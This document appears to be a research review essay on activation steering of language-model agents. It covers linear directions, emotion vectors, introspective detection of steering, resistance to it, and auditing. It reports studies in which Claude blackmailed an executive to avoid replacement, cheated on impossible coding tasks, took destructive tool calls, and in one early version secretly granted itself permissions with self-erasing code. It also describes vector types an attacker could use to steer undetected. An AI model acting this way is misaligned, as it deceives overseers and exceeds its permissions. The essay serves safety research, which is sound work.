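Researchers usually name a steering direction after the texts they used to find it, so the name is only a prediction of what will happen when someone adds the direction to an agent's activations mid-task. A developer who steers an agent along a direction called "honesty" assumes that the direction controls honesty. An agent that picks "focused" from a menu of steering vectors relies on the same assumption, and so does a company that keeps a model near one end of the Assistant Axis.

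### The dispute over linear directions

The prediction depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a trained language model represents high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Chris Olah of Anthropic has described two parts of it. The first, "intensity as scaling", is that a longer vector along a concept's direction means more of that concept. The second, "composition as addition", is that the sum of two concepts' vectors represents both concepts together. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports an experiment against each part.

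Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, found steering vectors by gradient descent instead of by subtracting averages. Gradient descent adjusted each vector in small steps until adding it made the desired outputs likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions more than necessary. In the first experiment, a single vector steered the model toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending only on the vector's strength. In the second, two vectors each steered toward a different task, but their sum steered toward a third task unrelated to either.

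This looks strange if one thinks of a model as adding up concepts, but the layers that come after the edit are not linear. If a is the projection of an activation on some direction, three ordinary network units can together compute

f(a) = max(0, a − 1) − 2 max(0, a − 2) + max(0, a − 3)

This equals 1 when a is 2, and 0 when a is below 1 or above 3. Anything the model computes from f will change under a medium push along the direction but not under a strong one. Similarly, the unit max(0, a + b − 1) is 0 if one of the projections a and b is 1 and the other is 0, and it is 1 if both are 1.

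An obvious objection is that Hewitt went looking for such vectors, and a search through thousands of dimensions can find unusual ones that subtracting averages would never produce. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd too, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. Hewitt also fairly challenges anyone who thinks some vectors are more natural to define "natural" in a way that rules out the counterexamples. Still, the experiments show only that a network can respond this way, and they don't measure how often it does so with ordinary steering vectors. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear and argues only that safety work shouldn't count on it.

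Developers can learn little about a steering direction's effect at one strength by testing it at another. This makes activation capping and feedback controllers harder to test, because the strength they apply changes from moment to moment.

A successful test also doesn't show which direction carries the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof. For small edits, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where J is a matrix that depends on the model and the input. If some other vector u has Ju = 0, then

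J(v + u) = Jv

so v + u steers just as v does, although it points elsewhere. There are infinitely many such vectors whenever J has any direction it ignores.

Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. They built sentiment vectors for a Llama model in two ways, and the two vectors pointed 123 degrees apart but had similar effects on the text. However, they compared the vectors only with each other, not with an unsteered model, so the effects would also look similar if neither vector did much. The finding is a bigger problem for researchers who want to know what truthfulness looks like inside a model than for developers, who can use any vector that works. Their only concern is that two vectors that match on the test prompts could differ on others, because J changes with the input.

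### Why steering varies between inputs

A label that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular input. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reported that, for every behaviour it tested, the same vector strengthened the behaviour on some inputs and weakened it on others. Some of the apparent success arose because models were easier to push towards a certain answer position or token, a bias unrelated to the intended concept.

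Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), investigated why steering vectors are unreliable. It tested difference-in-means vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3 per cent in some sets to 50 per cent in others, where the vector moved the model in the intended direction no more often than chance.

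Two measurements predicted how reliable a steering vector would be. The first is how closely the differences from individual pairs of examples align with their average, which is the steering vector. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the steering vector represents neither pair well. The second measurement is how cleanly the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector. Steering was unreliable where the two groups overlapped.

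Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples, but this did not solve the problem of unreliable vectors. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they performed about equally well and tended to do poorly on the same sets of questions. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single straight direction, so no choice of training prompts will produce a reliable vector for them.

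That is plausible, though the evidence comes from one model released in 2023 that only had to choose between two answers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) explains the most common kind of failure differently. In 30 to 90 per cent of failed cases, depending on the family of concepts being steered, the activation already pointed away from the steering direction, which the paper takes to mean that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. Whichever explanation is right, a developer can compute Braun's two measurements from the training examples before steering, and should be suspicious of a vector that does badly on them.

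### Five traits and one change in behaviour

Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from acting as an agent. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B in 1,800 short agent runs. In each of 50 scenarios, the agent could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Yap built vectors for five traits by training probes on sparse-autoencoder features and converting the probes' weights back into directions in activation space.

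The table gives the effects at strength 2, in standard deviations. The last column gives the measure Yap had assigned to each trait, such as the number of turns for persistence.

| Vector | Runs with no question to the user | Calls to other tools | The trait's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +1.00 | +0.94 |
| Tool-use eagerness | +0.68 | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| Persistence | +1.29 | +0.25 | −0.52 |
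| Risk calibration | +1.29 | +0.26 | +0.40 |
| Deference | +0.52 | +0.75 | −0.52 |

All five vectors made the agent ask the user less, and even the deference vector moved it towards acting alone. None affected the trait it was labelled with more than it affected everything else. Yap concludes that the vectors mostly move the agent along a single axis, from deferring to the user to acting alone.

The axis is less certain than the table suggests, because the measure counts an agent as autonomous when it stops asking questions, even if it has stopped calling tools altogether. Yap reports that at this strength the persistence and risk vectors suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions, so the two highest numbers probably come from agents that stopped calling tools. The evidence is better for the other three vectors, which increased calls to other tools. With the autonomy vector,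 for example, questions to the user fell from 78 to 5 per cent of all tool calls, and running code rose from none to 48 per cent.

The deference vector may also be having the effect its training examples described. Yap's examples of deference were about following instructions literally and not challenging the user, so an agent steered that way might well get on with the task instead of asking about it. Counting whether the agent asks a question would then measure something other than the deference in those examples. Even so, the vector wouldn't help a company that added "deference" hoping its agent would check before acting.

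Yap's results with a tool-use vector also help answer the objection to Hewitt, because nobody designed the vector to go wrong. At strength 2, the share of runs with no tool calls rose from 38 to 58 per cent, although the vector was supposed to increase tool use. At strength 3, the agent made more than three times as many calls as it did without steering, and 88 per cent of them were web searches. These results come from one model and 50 scenarios, but they show that an ordinary vector's effect can change in kind with its strength.

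### Controlling tool use without a clean direction

A probe that predicts a trait well may not work well as a steering vector. In Yap's study, the probes for risk calibration and tool use predicted their traits equally well at the same layer of the model. Steering with the tool-use probe changed what the agent did, while steering with the risk probe only suppressed its behaviour.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The agents began every step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". The researchers subtracted the average activation at a tool's heading from the average at the reasoning heading, and added the resulting vector whenever the model was about to write a heading. On mathematics questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from 1.93 tool calls per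 question to 0.35, and its accuracy fell only from 51 to 48 per cent. On questions about current facts, where the agent needed to search, accuracy fell from 56 to 45 per cent. Removing the activations' projection on the vector increased tool use in all five models.

Steering with the vector worked in both directions, but activations at tool headings were widely scattered, with some pointing along the vector and others against it. If the vector stood for a stable concept of tool use, they should all have pointed away from it. Activations at reasoning headings had almost no projection on the vector. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe could tell code headings from reasoning headings perfectly, yet steering along the probe's direction left 1.24 tool calls per mathematics question, compared with 0.24 for the difference vector. Chen, Siu and colleagues leave open why the vector controls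 tool use so well despite this geometry, but they suggest that the headings concentrate the decision in a single token, where it is easy to influence.

The steering vector may partly encode the output format. A vector built from the heading format still removed 64 per cent of tool calls when Llama 3.1 8B wrote its actions in JSON, but a vector built from the JSON format removed only 15.5 per cent when the model used headings. A company that changed its agent's output format could therefore lose most of the steering effect, even if it kept the same vector.

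*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studies which tool a model picks, while Chen, Siu and colleagues studied whether it uses one at all. Their findings therefore mostly don't conflict, although they appear to. The 2026 paper averages a model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool, predicts the tool for a new request by finding the closest average, and switches tools by adding the difference between two averages. It also reports that steering at the last layer can change only the first token of the output, so steering there can't redirect a weather request to a tool called get_news if the weather tool's name also begins with "get". At that layer, a direction labeled with a tool's name steers only toward the first token of that name.

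### Emotion directions in Claude

Emotion vectors provide the best test of labels so far, because researchers at Anthropic have tested how they affect safety-relevant behaviour in the company's own models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) chose 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. They skipped the first 49 tokens of each story because the emotion might not be clear that early. They computed each vector by difference-in-means, with the average across all emotions as the baseline, and then removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text.

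Several checks support the labels. In documents the researchers had not used to build the vectors, each vector responded most strongly to text about its own emotion. When a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, changing only the number of milligrams changed the readings, so the vectors respond to what a message means and not just to its wording. In other models, steering changes the tone of the text to match the labels. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which text was which all recognised the intended shift between joy and anger, although steering towards anger mostly produced garbled profanity.

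Conduct is harder to predict than tone. In one scenario, Claude played an email assistant that learns that a company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Adding a "desperate" vector with 5 per cent of the typical length of an activation raised the rate to 72 per cent, and adding a "calm" vector of the same length lowered it to zero. In another test, Claude had to write code for requirements that no honest solution could meet, and stronger steering with the same two vectors changed how often it cheated.

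The table lists these results with two others from Sofroniew and colleagues and one from the system card (safety report) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| Behaviour | Steering towards calm or similar emotions | Steering towards desperation or other negative emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Falls from 22% to 0% | Rises to 72% with "desperate", falls with "sad" |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Falls to about 10% | Rises to about 70% with "desperate" |
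| Agreeing with users' false beliefs | Rises | Mixed |
| Destructive tool calls (Mythos Preview) | Rise | Fall with "frustration" and "paranoia" |

No emotion in the table is safe in every respect. The "calm" vector stops blackmail and reduces cheating, but it also makes the model more sycophantic. Steered with the related "loving" vector, Claude told a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters to stop fearing their gift. Some effects also differ in smaller ways from what the labels suggest. Weak steering toward "angry" increased blackmail, but under strong steering Claude told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Steering against "nervous" also increased blackmail, apparently because the model no longer hesitated over whether blackmail was wrong.

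Emotion vectors can have effects that readers wouldn't expect from their names. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* gave steered models a German questionnaire that matches voters to parties. In Mistral 7B, positive emotion vectors moved answers on individual policies to the left, and negative ones moved them to the right. The other two models gave nearly the same answers however they were steered, so the effect may be specific to Mistral.

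### Negative emotions and destructive actions

The result in the last row of the table also surprised Anthropic. Its researchers collected real cases in which Claude, working as a coding agent inside the company, had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each record off just before the harmful step and let the model continue with different vectors added. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. It deliberated more and took fewer destructive actions with vectors for "frustration" and "paranoia", and also with vectors for the character traits "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical".

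The card therefore supports the claim that amplifying negative emotions made the agent less destructive, with two qualifications. The experiments used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, in which the problem was worse. The card's chart also shows only the gap between steering towards each emotion and steering against it, not how far amplification alone would reduce the rate of destructive actions from its normal level. Records of the unsteered model are consistent with the claim, since positive emotions tended to be stronger, and negative ones weaker, just before a destructive action.

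Anthropic's explanation is that negative emotions push the model to stop and think, while positive ones push it to act. This fits the result in hindsight, but a developer who relied on the labels would probably have chosen "calm" and made the agent more dangerous.

The card contains an even clearer case of a label that correctly describes the input but would lead a reader to expect the wrong effect. One sparse-autoencoder feature responds to unsafe and risky code. Amplifying it in an agent that was searching for credentials it had no right to made the agent stop and refuse. Suppressing the feature also ended the search, because the agent then did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common, and stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, and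 that the disapproval has the greater effect only at high strength.

### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes that the emotion vectors track the kind of situation the model is in rather than emotions. Such situations include having few options left, or having a clear path and the tools to follow it. People describe these situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would partly capture them. If this is right, steering would work only where emotion and situation go together.

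Peiris, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, argues mainly from the Mythos Preview card. The "paranoia" vector is named for an emotion and the "perfectionist" vector for a character trait, yet both made the agent more careful, as one would expect if both put the model into a context where mistakes have serious consequences. In another episode, the model failed to prove something unprovable and then presented a wrong proof. The "desperate" reading fell once the model had settled on a trick, and the "satisfied" reading rose as it presented the result. The model had achieved nothing to be satisfied about, but its situation had changed from being stuck to handing in finished work.

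The second example is weaker than it looks, because people also feel satisfied with wrong answers. Peiris gives more weight to a coding task on which "desperate" steering raised cheating from 30 to 100 per cent while the text stayed composed. There the steering changed the model's behaviour but not its tone, which is the reverse of what Peiris concludes. In the blackmail scenario, however, the same vector made the model's reasoning frantic.

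Peiris proposes using episodes in which the model concealed its actions to distinguish the two interpretations. In one, an early version of Mythos Preview gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code that erased itself afterwards. Anthropic examined this episode with sparse-autoencoder features and found that those for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but it did not report the activity of the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors are flat while the concealment features are active, they miss something that matters for safety. If they show a recognisable pattern that follows the features, the emotional interpretation gains support. Peiris also suggests measuring the features on the coding tasks, to see whether those linked to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does. Anthropic could run both tests with data it already has.

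The tests are worth running, but a flat reading would show only that emotion vectors leave something out. It wouldn't show that the "desperate" vector represents a situation in the cases where it does have an effect. Testing that would require stories that separate emotion from situation, with people who stay calm in a desperate situation and people who panic in a safe one. Researchers could then build one vector for the emotion and another for the situation and see which increases blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues partly did this by using the same 100 topics for every emotion, though a story about a desperate character will still tend to add desperate circumstances. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* goes further by keeping emotion words out of the input and having the model express different emotions in response. But that isolates how a model expresses an emotion, which may differ from what drives its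 decisions.

### The welfare objection

The result on destructive actions suggests that a company could protect its users' files by keeping its coding agents frustrated or paranoid. If that caused the agents anything like distress, the company would be inflicting it on every running copy, for hours at a time, to prevent mistakes that it could perhaps prevent in other ways. Companies have a reason to try it, because Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes takes destructive actions while representing them internally as transgressions.

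People usually reply that nothing shows these models feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues report finding representations of emotion concepts that influence behaviour, but say this does not imply subjective experience. They also found that the same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. Amplifying the "afraid" vector might therefore be more like making a novelist think about fear than frightening someone.

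Those who take the objection seriously need only claim that the model might suffer. *Why So Emotional, Claude?*, a commentary on the emotion research, connects it to a 2024 report by the philosophers David Chalmers, Jeff Sebo and others, which argued that companies should prepare for AI systems that matter morally. The report advised companies to trust evidence about a system's internals over its behaviour, because a language model can perform feelings it doesn't have. Emotion vectors are internal evidence, and one of the main ways they differ is in how positive or negative the emotion is. This makes them hard to dismiss as mere performance.

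The strength of the objection depends partly on whether the label is right. If the "paranoia" vector represents a situation in which mistakes have serious consequences, amplifying it is more like warning the agent than upsetting it, and the objection is much weaker. If the vector represents something that works in the model as paranoia works in people, the objection still applies for anyone who thinks such states might matter morally. Peiris's question about what the vectors track is therefore relevant to welfare, but answering it can't settle the matter, because even a correctly labelled emotion might involve no experience.

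A second reply is that the company can use the "cautious" or "analytical" vector instead, since both also reduced destructive actions and neither sounds like distress. This is the better choice if the labels are right, but it relies on them as much as the objection does. "Cautious" and "paranoia" both made the model deliberate more, and they may be different names for the same internal change. Anthropic could start by measuring how much the two vectors overlap, though Yap's results show that vectors with very different directions can have similar effects.

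The dilemma may be avoidable. Anthropic found that the model took fewer destructive actions when it wrote out its reasoning first, and that the helpful vectors seemed to work by encouraging it to do so. A company could therefore require its agent to reason before any tool call that is hard to undo, or require a person to approve the call. Neither measure induces an emotion, so a developer should try both before considering "paranoia".

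Consent is also a concern, even when the model is steered towards pleasant emotions. According to *Section 5*, an online summary of the card's welfare assessment, Mythos Preview repeatedly raised the steering of its features as a concern about its autonomy when interviewed. This is weak evidence of what the model wants, if it wants anything. In 83 per cent of the interviews, the model warned that its training might make such reports unreliable.

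Steering an agent towards happiness for its own sake would involve the same uncertainty about labels. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* warns against interventions that only make a model appear happier. The "peaceful" vector could be such an intervention, and in Anthropic's experiments it also led the agent to take more destructive actions.

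## Whether models notice steering and counteract it

Even a correctly labelled steering vector can fail if the model detects the edit and works against it. This resistance defeats a safeguard when a company has capped an agent's activations to keep it from doing harm, but it protects users when an intruder on the company's servers is steering the agent towards harm. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that a model has no way to tell helpful steering from an attack.

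Noticing steering and counteracting it are separate abilities. A model could accurately report an edit to its internal states and still behave as the edit pushes it to, or it could return to its usual behaviour without reporting anything.

### Asking models about injected concepts

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began this line of research in 2025 with *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they noticed anything. In some trials, Lindsey added a steering vector for a concept such as bread, which the models could not have inferred from the prompt. Claude Opus detected about one injection in five and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without one, according to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026).

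The model reported the injected concept only when the steering strength was right. Under very strong steering, the concept dominated its response and went unreported. When Lindsey injected the concept at later layers, the model sometimes noticed only after it had started talking about it. Lindsey calls the ability to notice injected concepts "highly unreliable and context-dependent" but thinks it may grow as models improve.

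Lindsey calls this introspection. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what introspection is, even in people. Some connect it closely with consciousness and others consider it an illusion, as Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) explains.

### What a "yes" means

Naming the injected concept is weak evidence that a model detects the injection, because adding a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not it does. The dispute is mostly about why the model answers "yes" when asked if it detects an injection.

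A model that says it detects an injection may simply have become more inclined to say yes to anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B lean towards "yes" just as much when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Trials without an injection can't rule this out, because the bias appears only when there is one. Lindsey also tested unrelated questions and still found an effect in Claude, so the explanation fits the small Llama model better than the larger Claude models.

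The same Llama model did much better on questions where a bias towards "yes" doesn't help. When one of ten sentences contained an injection, it picked the right one up to 88 per cent of the time. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83 per cent of the time. Both abilities were limited to injections in the first few of the model's 32 layers, whereas steering meant to change behaviour is usually applied in much deeper layers.

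Models may instead sense that something is unusual without knowing that anyone has edited their activations. To test this, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but nobody edited the activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, frequently reported these as injections too. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude only that this kind of test can't show that models introspect, not that models are unable to. They point out that a simple rule could detect steering without any self-knowledge, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too large.

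Models also seem to be poor at identifying what was injected. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald ran nearly 88,000 injection trials on two large open models and concluded that the models can detect an injection without identifying its content. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found slightly better identification. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the recovered signal carried up to 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, while perfect identification would take about 3.2 bits (log₂ 9).

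### The mechanism behind detection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the computation that makes a model answer "yes" when it detects an injected vector. In Gemma 3 27B, they found features just after the injected layer that respond to edits in many different directions, and more strongly to stronger edits. These features suppress a later group that otherwise makes the model answer "no". In some cases, adding a vector and subtracting the same vector both triggered detection, which a single direction for saying "yes" could not explain.

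The ability to detect an injection comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before any chat training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one. Another open model, OLMo, reliably answered "no" in trials without an injection only after preference training, and fine-tuning on good answers alone did not have this effect.

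These findings are compatible with those of Singh and colleagues. A circuit that responds to many kinds of disturbance is roughly what one would expect if models have a general sense that something is unusual. The sensitivity to edits is real, but whether it counts as introspection depends on how introspection is defined.

Models can also detect more than they report. Macar and colleagues suspected that refusal training teaches models to deny having internal states. When they removed Gemma's refusal direction, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, though false alarms also rose, from zero to 7.3 per cent. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, Qwen denied the injections in its answers while its middle layers carried a clear signal of them. Giving it accurate information about how models might introspect raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage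 points. A steered agent's denial that anything is wrong is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't detected the steering.

Nobody normally tells a deployed agent that it might be steered, which probably makes it worse at reporting steering. When Macar and colleagues asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual, without explaining injections, it detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms.

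### What the dispute means for operators

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of this research and repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors explain much of what looks like introspection. The models most likely to be capable of introspection can be studied only inside the companies that make them, so Shiller puts the burden of proof on researchers with that access. This seems fair, since Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the Claude models that started the debate.

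*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, gives the most useful definition of introspection for operators. A process counts only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than an outsider could get with the same computation or less. A probe at the steered layer would probably catch far more than one edit in five, so an operator who wants to detect tampering should use the probe, whatever the model may know about itself.

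If the sceptics are right, an agent's reports of steering are also ambiguous. A strange web page might lead it to report steering that never happened, or it might attribute the effects of real steering to the text it had just read.

An agent doesn't need introspection to react to steering. A general sense that something is wrong could be enough to make it abandon a plan or start again. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a model won't notice steering, even if every report of introspection has a simpler explanation. If models can introspect, a model that detects steering still won't necessarily resist it.

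### Models trained to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) provide the clearest evidence that models can detect steering without resisting it. They fine-tuned seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injected concepts, using 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of the new concepts and named 71.2 per cent. Before training, the seven models had detected between 0 and 8 per cent. After training, none of them reported an injection when nothing had been injected.

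The researchers then asked five of the models 150 factual questions while steering them towards a particular wrong answer, and averaged the results over six steering strengths.

| Model | Concepts detected, before training (%) | Concepts detected, after training (%) | Steered to the wrong answer, before training (%) | Steered to the wrong answer, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
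| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

Every model became easier to steer after training, but detecting the steering is probably not the cause. Under the strongest steering, 55 per cent of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, so they couldn't count as the intended wrong answer. The trained version stayed fluent under the same steering and gave that wrong answer more often, so its higher score partly reflects that fluency.

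The fine-tuning also did damage. Gemma's susceptibility to steering rose the most, and its score on school mathematics fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1 per cent of harmful requests before training and 23 per cent afterwards. With a compliance vector added, the trained version complied 32 to 36 points more often than the original, but 22 points of that gap existed without steering. The smaller Qwen detects nearly twice as many concepts as Llama 3 8B, yet its susceptibility rose less than half as much as Llama's.

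Fonseca Rivera and Africa mention this damage as one explanation. The other is that the computation behind the verbal report doesn't affect the computation that chooses the answer. Chen and colleagues found a similar separation between an agent's judgement of a tool call and its choice to make it. Fine-tuning a second set of models on the same amount of unrelated material would show how much of the effect comes from learning to detect steering.

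### Which edits are easiest to detect

Training a model to detect steering also works only for some types of vector. A Gemma model trained on difference-in-means vectors detected 89 per cent of new ones and 91 per cent of vectors taken from a simple probe. But it detected only 1 per cent of vectors built from the direction along which activations vary most, the method Lee and colleagues used for one of their refusal vectors. A company or an attacker could therefore steer such a model unnoticed by using a type of vector it rarely detects.

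Strength matters too. In the simplest case, the ease of detecting an edit depends on

α / s

where α is the size of the push and s is the standard deviation of ordinary activations along the same direction. If s is 2, a push of 1 is lost in normal variation, while a push of 8 stands out clearly. In Gemma, detection rose from 0 to 94 per cent when the researchers made the vector four times as strong.

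This suggests that capping might be harder to detect than adding a vector, because it only raises a projection to a level common in ordinary responses. However, a good detector would compare each activation with what is normal for that prompt. The projection would normally be low during a persona-based jailbreak, so a capped value could stand out. The detection experiments all added vectors, so they did not test whether capping is harder to detect.

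### Recovery in mid-answer

McKenzie and colleagues tested directly whether models counteract steering. They gave five open models 38 prompts asking for explanations of everyday and technical matters, and boosted an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature on every token the models wrote. They set the strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 90 without steering. Another language model then looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and judged whether the new attempt was better.

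In one case, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sound explanation with a stray reference to optics. It restarted in 7.4 per cent of its steered answers and improved in 3.8 per cent. The other four models, all Llama or Gemma models with at most 27 billion parameters, recovered less than 1 per cent of the time. None of the 7,892 answers produced without steering included a restart.

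To find out what triggers a restart, the researchers copied the off-topic opening of a steered answer into an unsteered Llama and let it continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those restarts succeeded. Off-topic text alone is enough to cause a restart, without the model detecting the steering. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases and about half of those restarts succeeded, so steering made restarts both rarer and less successful.

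Something besides a good opening may help a steered model after it restarts. With the steering still on, Llama scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening text, 30.4 when continuing from a good opening written without steering, and 54.5 when continuing from its own correction. The last result may be partly due to selection, because the researchers define these episodes as ones in which the second attempt was better. The wording of the correction may also help, or the model may be using the steering itself as a clue to what it should suppress.

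McKenzie and colleagues argue that this resistance could interfere with both safety steering and attacks. They tested neither, and their control suggests that the two may differ. If a model restarts because its text looks wrong, it would have little to correct when a vector makes it more careful, but a lot when a crude attack makes it write nonsense or threats. A model with harmful aims might instead treat the careful text as the mistake.

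A sentence in the prompt can also change how often a model recovers. Telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. A company could use such an instruction to protect an agent from tampering, but would have to check that it didn't weaken the company's own steering.

Counting only the times a model says it is starting over misses any recovery it makes silently. Hahami and colleagues found that when they injected a vector into Llama 3.1 8B, its effect along its own direction shrank rapidly over the following layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so later layers were adding something in the opposite direction. Even a small model can therefore partly cancel an edit without mentioning it.

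### The forecast that steering will stop working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an online essay, predicts that simple steering with a single vector will fail on stronger models. Let α_min be the weakest steering that changes the behaviour and α_max the strongest that leaves the model coherent. Steering works only if

α_min < α_max

The essay argues that better models will recover from weak steering more often, which raises α_min, until no usable strength remains.

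The author tested this on Gemma 3 models of different sizes, trying to make them say that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The steering vector was the difference between a model's activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in the same sentence. At some steering strengths, smaller models gave the wrong answer while still solving simple coding problems. The larger ones became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. The same trend appeared with two more questions, but only across the three smallest models.

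The rest of the forecast is extrapolation. The author compares resistance to steering with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which went from a curiosity in Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to a serious problem for evaluators by February 2026. But no one has tracked resistance over time in the same way. McKenzie and colleagues found substantial recovery in only one model, and can't say whether its size, design or training was responsible. They cite earlier work on Llama 2 that also found steering less effective in larger models.

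In the comments, the author gave a likelier reason the owl test was hard. Larger models may store facts more redundantly, which would make false ones especially hard to impose. Another commenter objected that the author had tried only the simplest kind of steering. The author agreed that better methods might keep working but said safety would then depend on finding new ones for each generation of models, which is a good argument against relying on steering alone.

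The strongest evidence against the forecast comes from Claude models. Sofroniew and colleagues needed only weak emotion vectors to change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail, and similar vectors changed how often Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions. Both models are much more capable than any Gemma 3 model. Safety steering usually aims to change tendencies like these rather than to make a model believe that a falcon is an owl.

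Still, developers shouldn't assume that today's results will last. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on newer models and found that 44 per cent had largely disappeared, most of them about failures that newer models no longer show. Poor detection of steering and weak resistance to it are similar failures, so the forecast could come true, though "soon" is a guess. A developer who relies on steering should measure α_min and α_max again for every new model.

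In a decisive experiment, researchers would steer a current frontier agent during sandboxed tasks of several hundred steps, using edits that a company might deploy, such as a cap or a vector for caution. They would compare these edits with steering towards harmful actions, steering with an unrelated vector of equal size, and no steering. In half the runs, they would tell the agent that someone might be steering it. They would record harmful actions, completed tasks, restarts, and how much of each edit remains at the last layer. They would then repeat the test on several generations of the same model family, using the best vectors they could build for each.

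The forecast would be right if the usable range of steering strengths disappeared from one model generation to the next, or if steering at a constant strength lost its effect on harmful actions during a task. If the agent recovered from harmful steering much more often than from safety steering, its resistance would be worth keeping. Only the model's developer, or someone it gives access to the activations, could run this experiment.

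## Whether a steered agent can still be audited

Auditors check whether an AI system behaves as its developer claims. They may work for a government, an outside firm or a separate team at the developer, and they do much of this checking by sending test prompts and studying the replies. Steering makes this harder because the model they test may differ from the one in use, prompts may not put an unsteered model into the states that steering does, and an edit to a model's activations can erase the sign that triggered the edit. But the access to activations that lets a company steer a model also lets an auditor look for things its replies don't reveal.

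### Testing the model that users get

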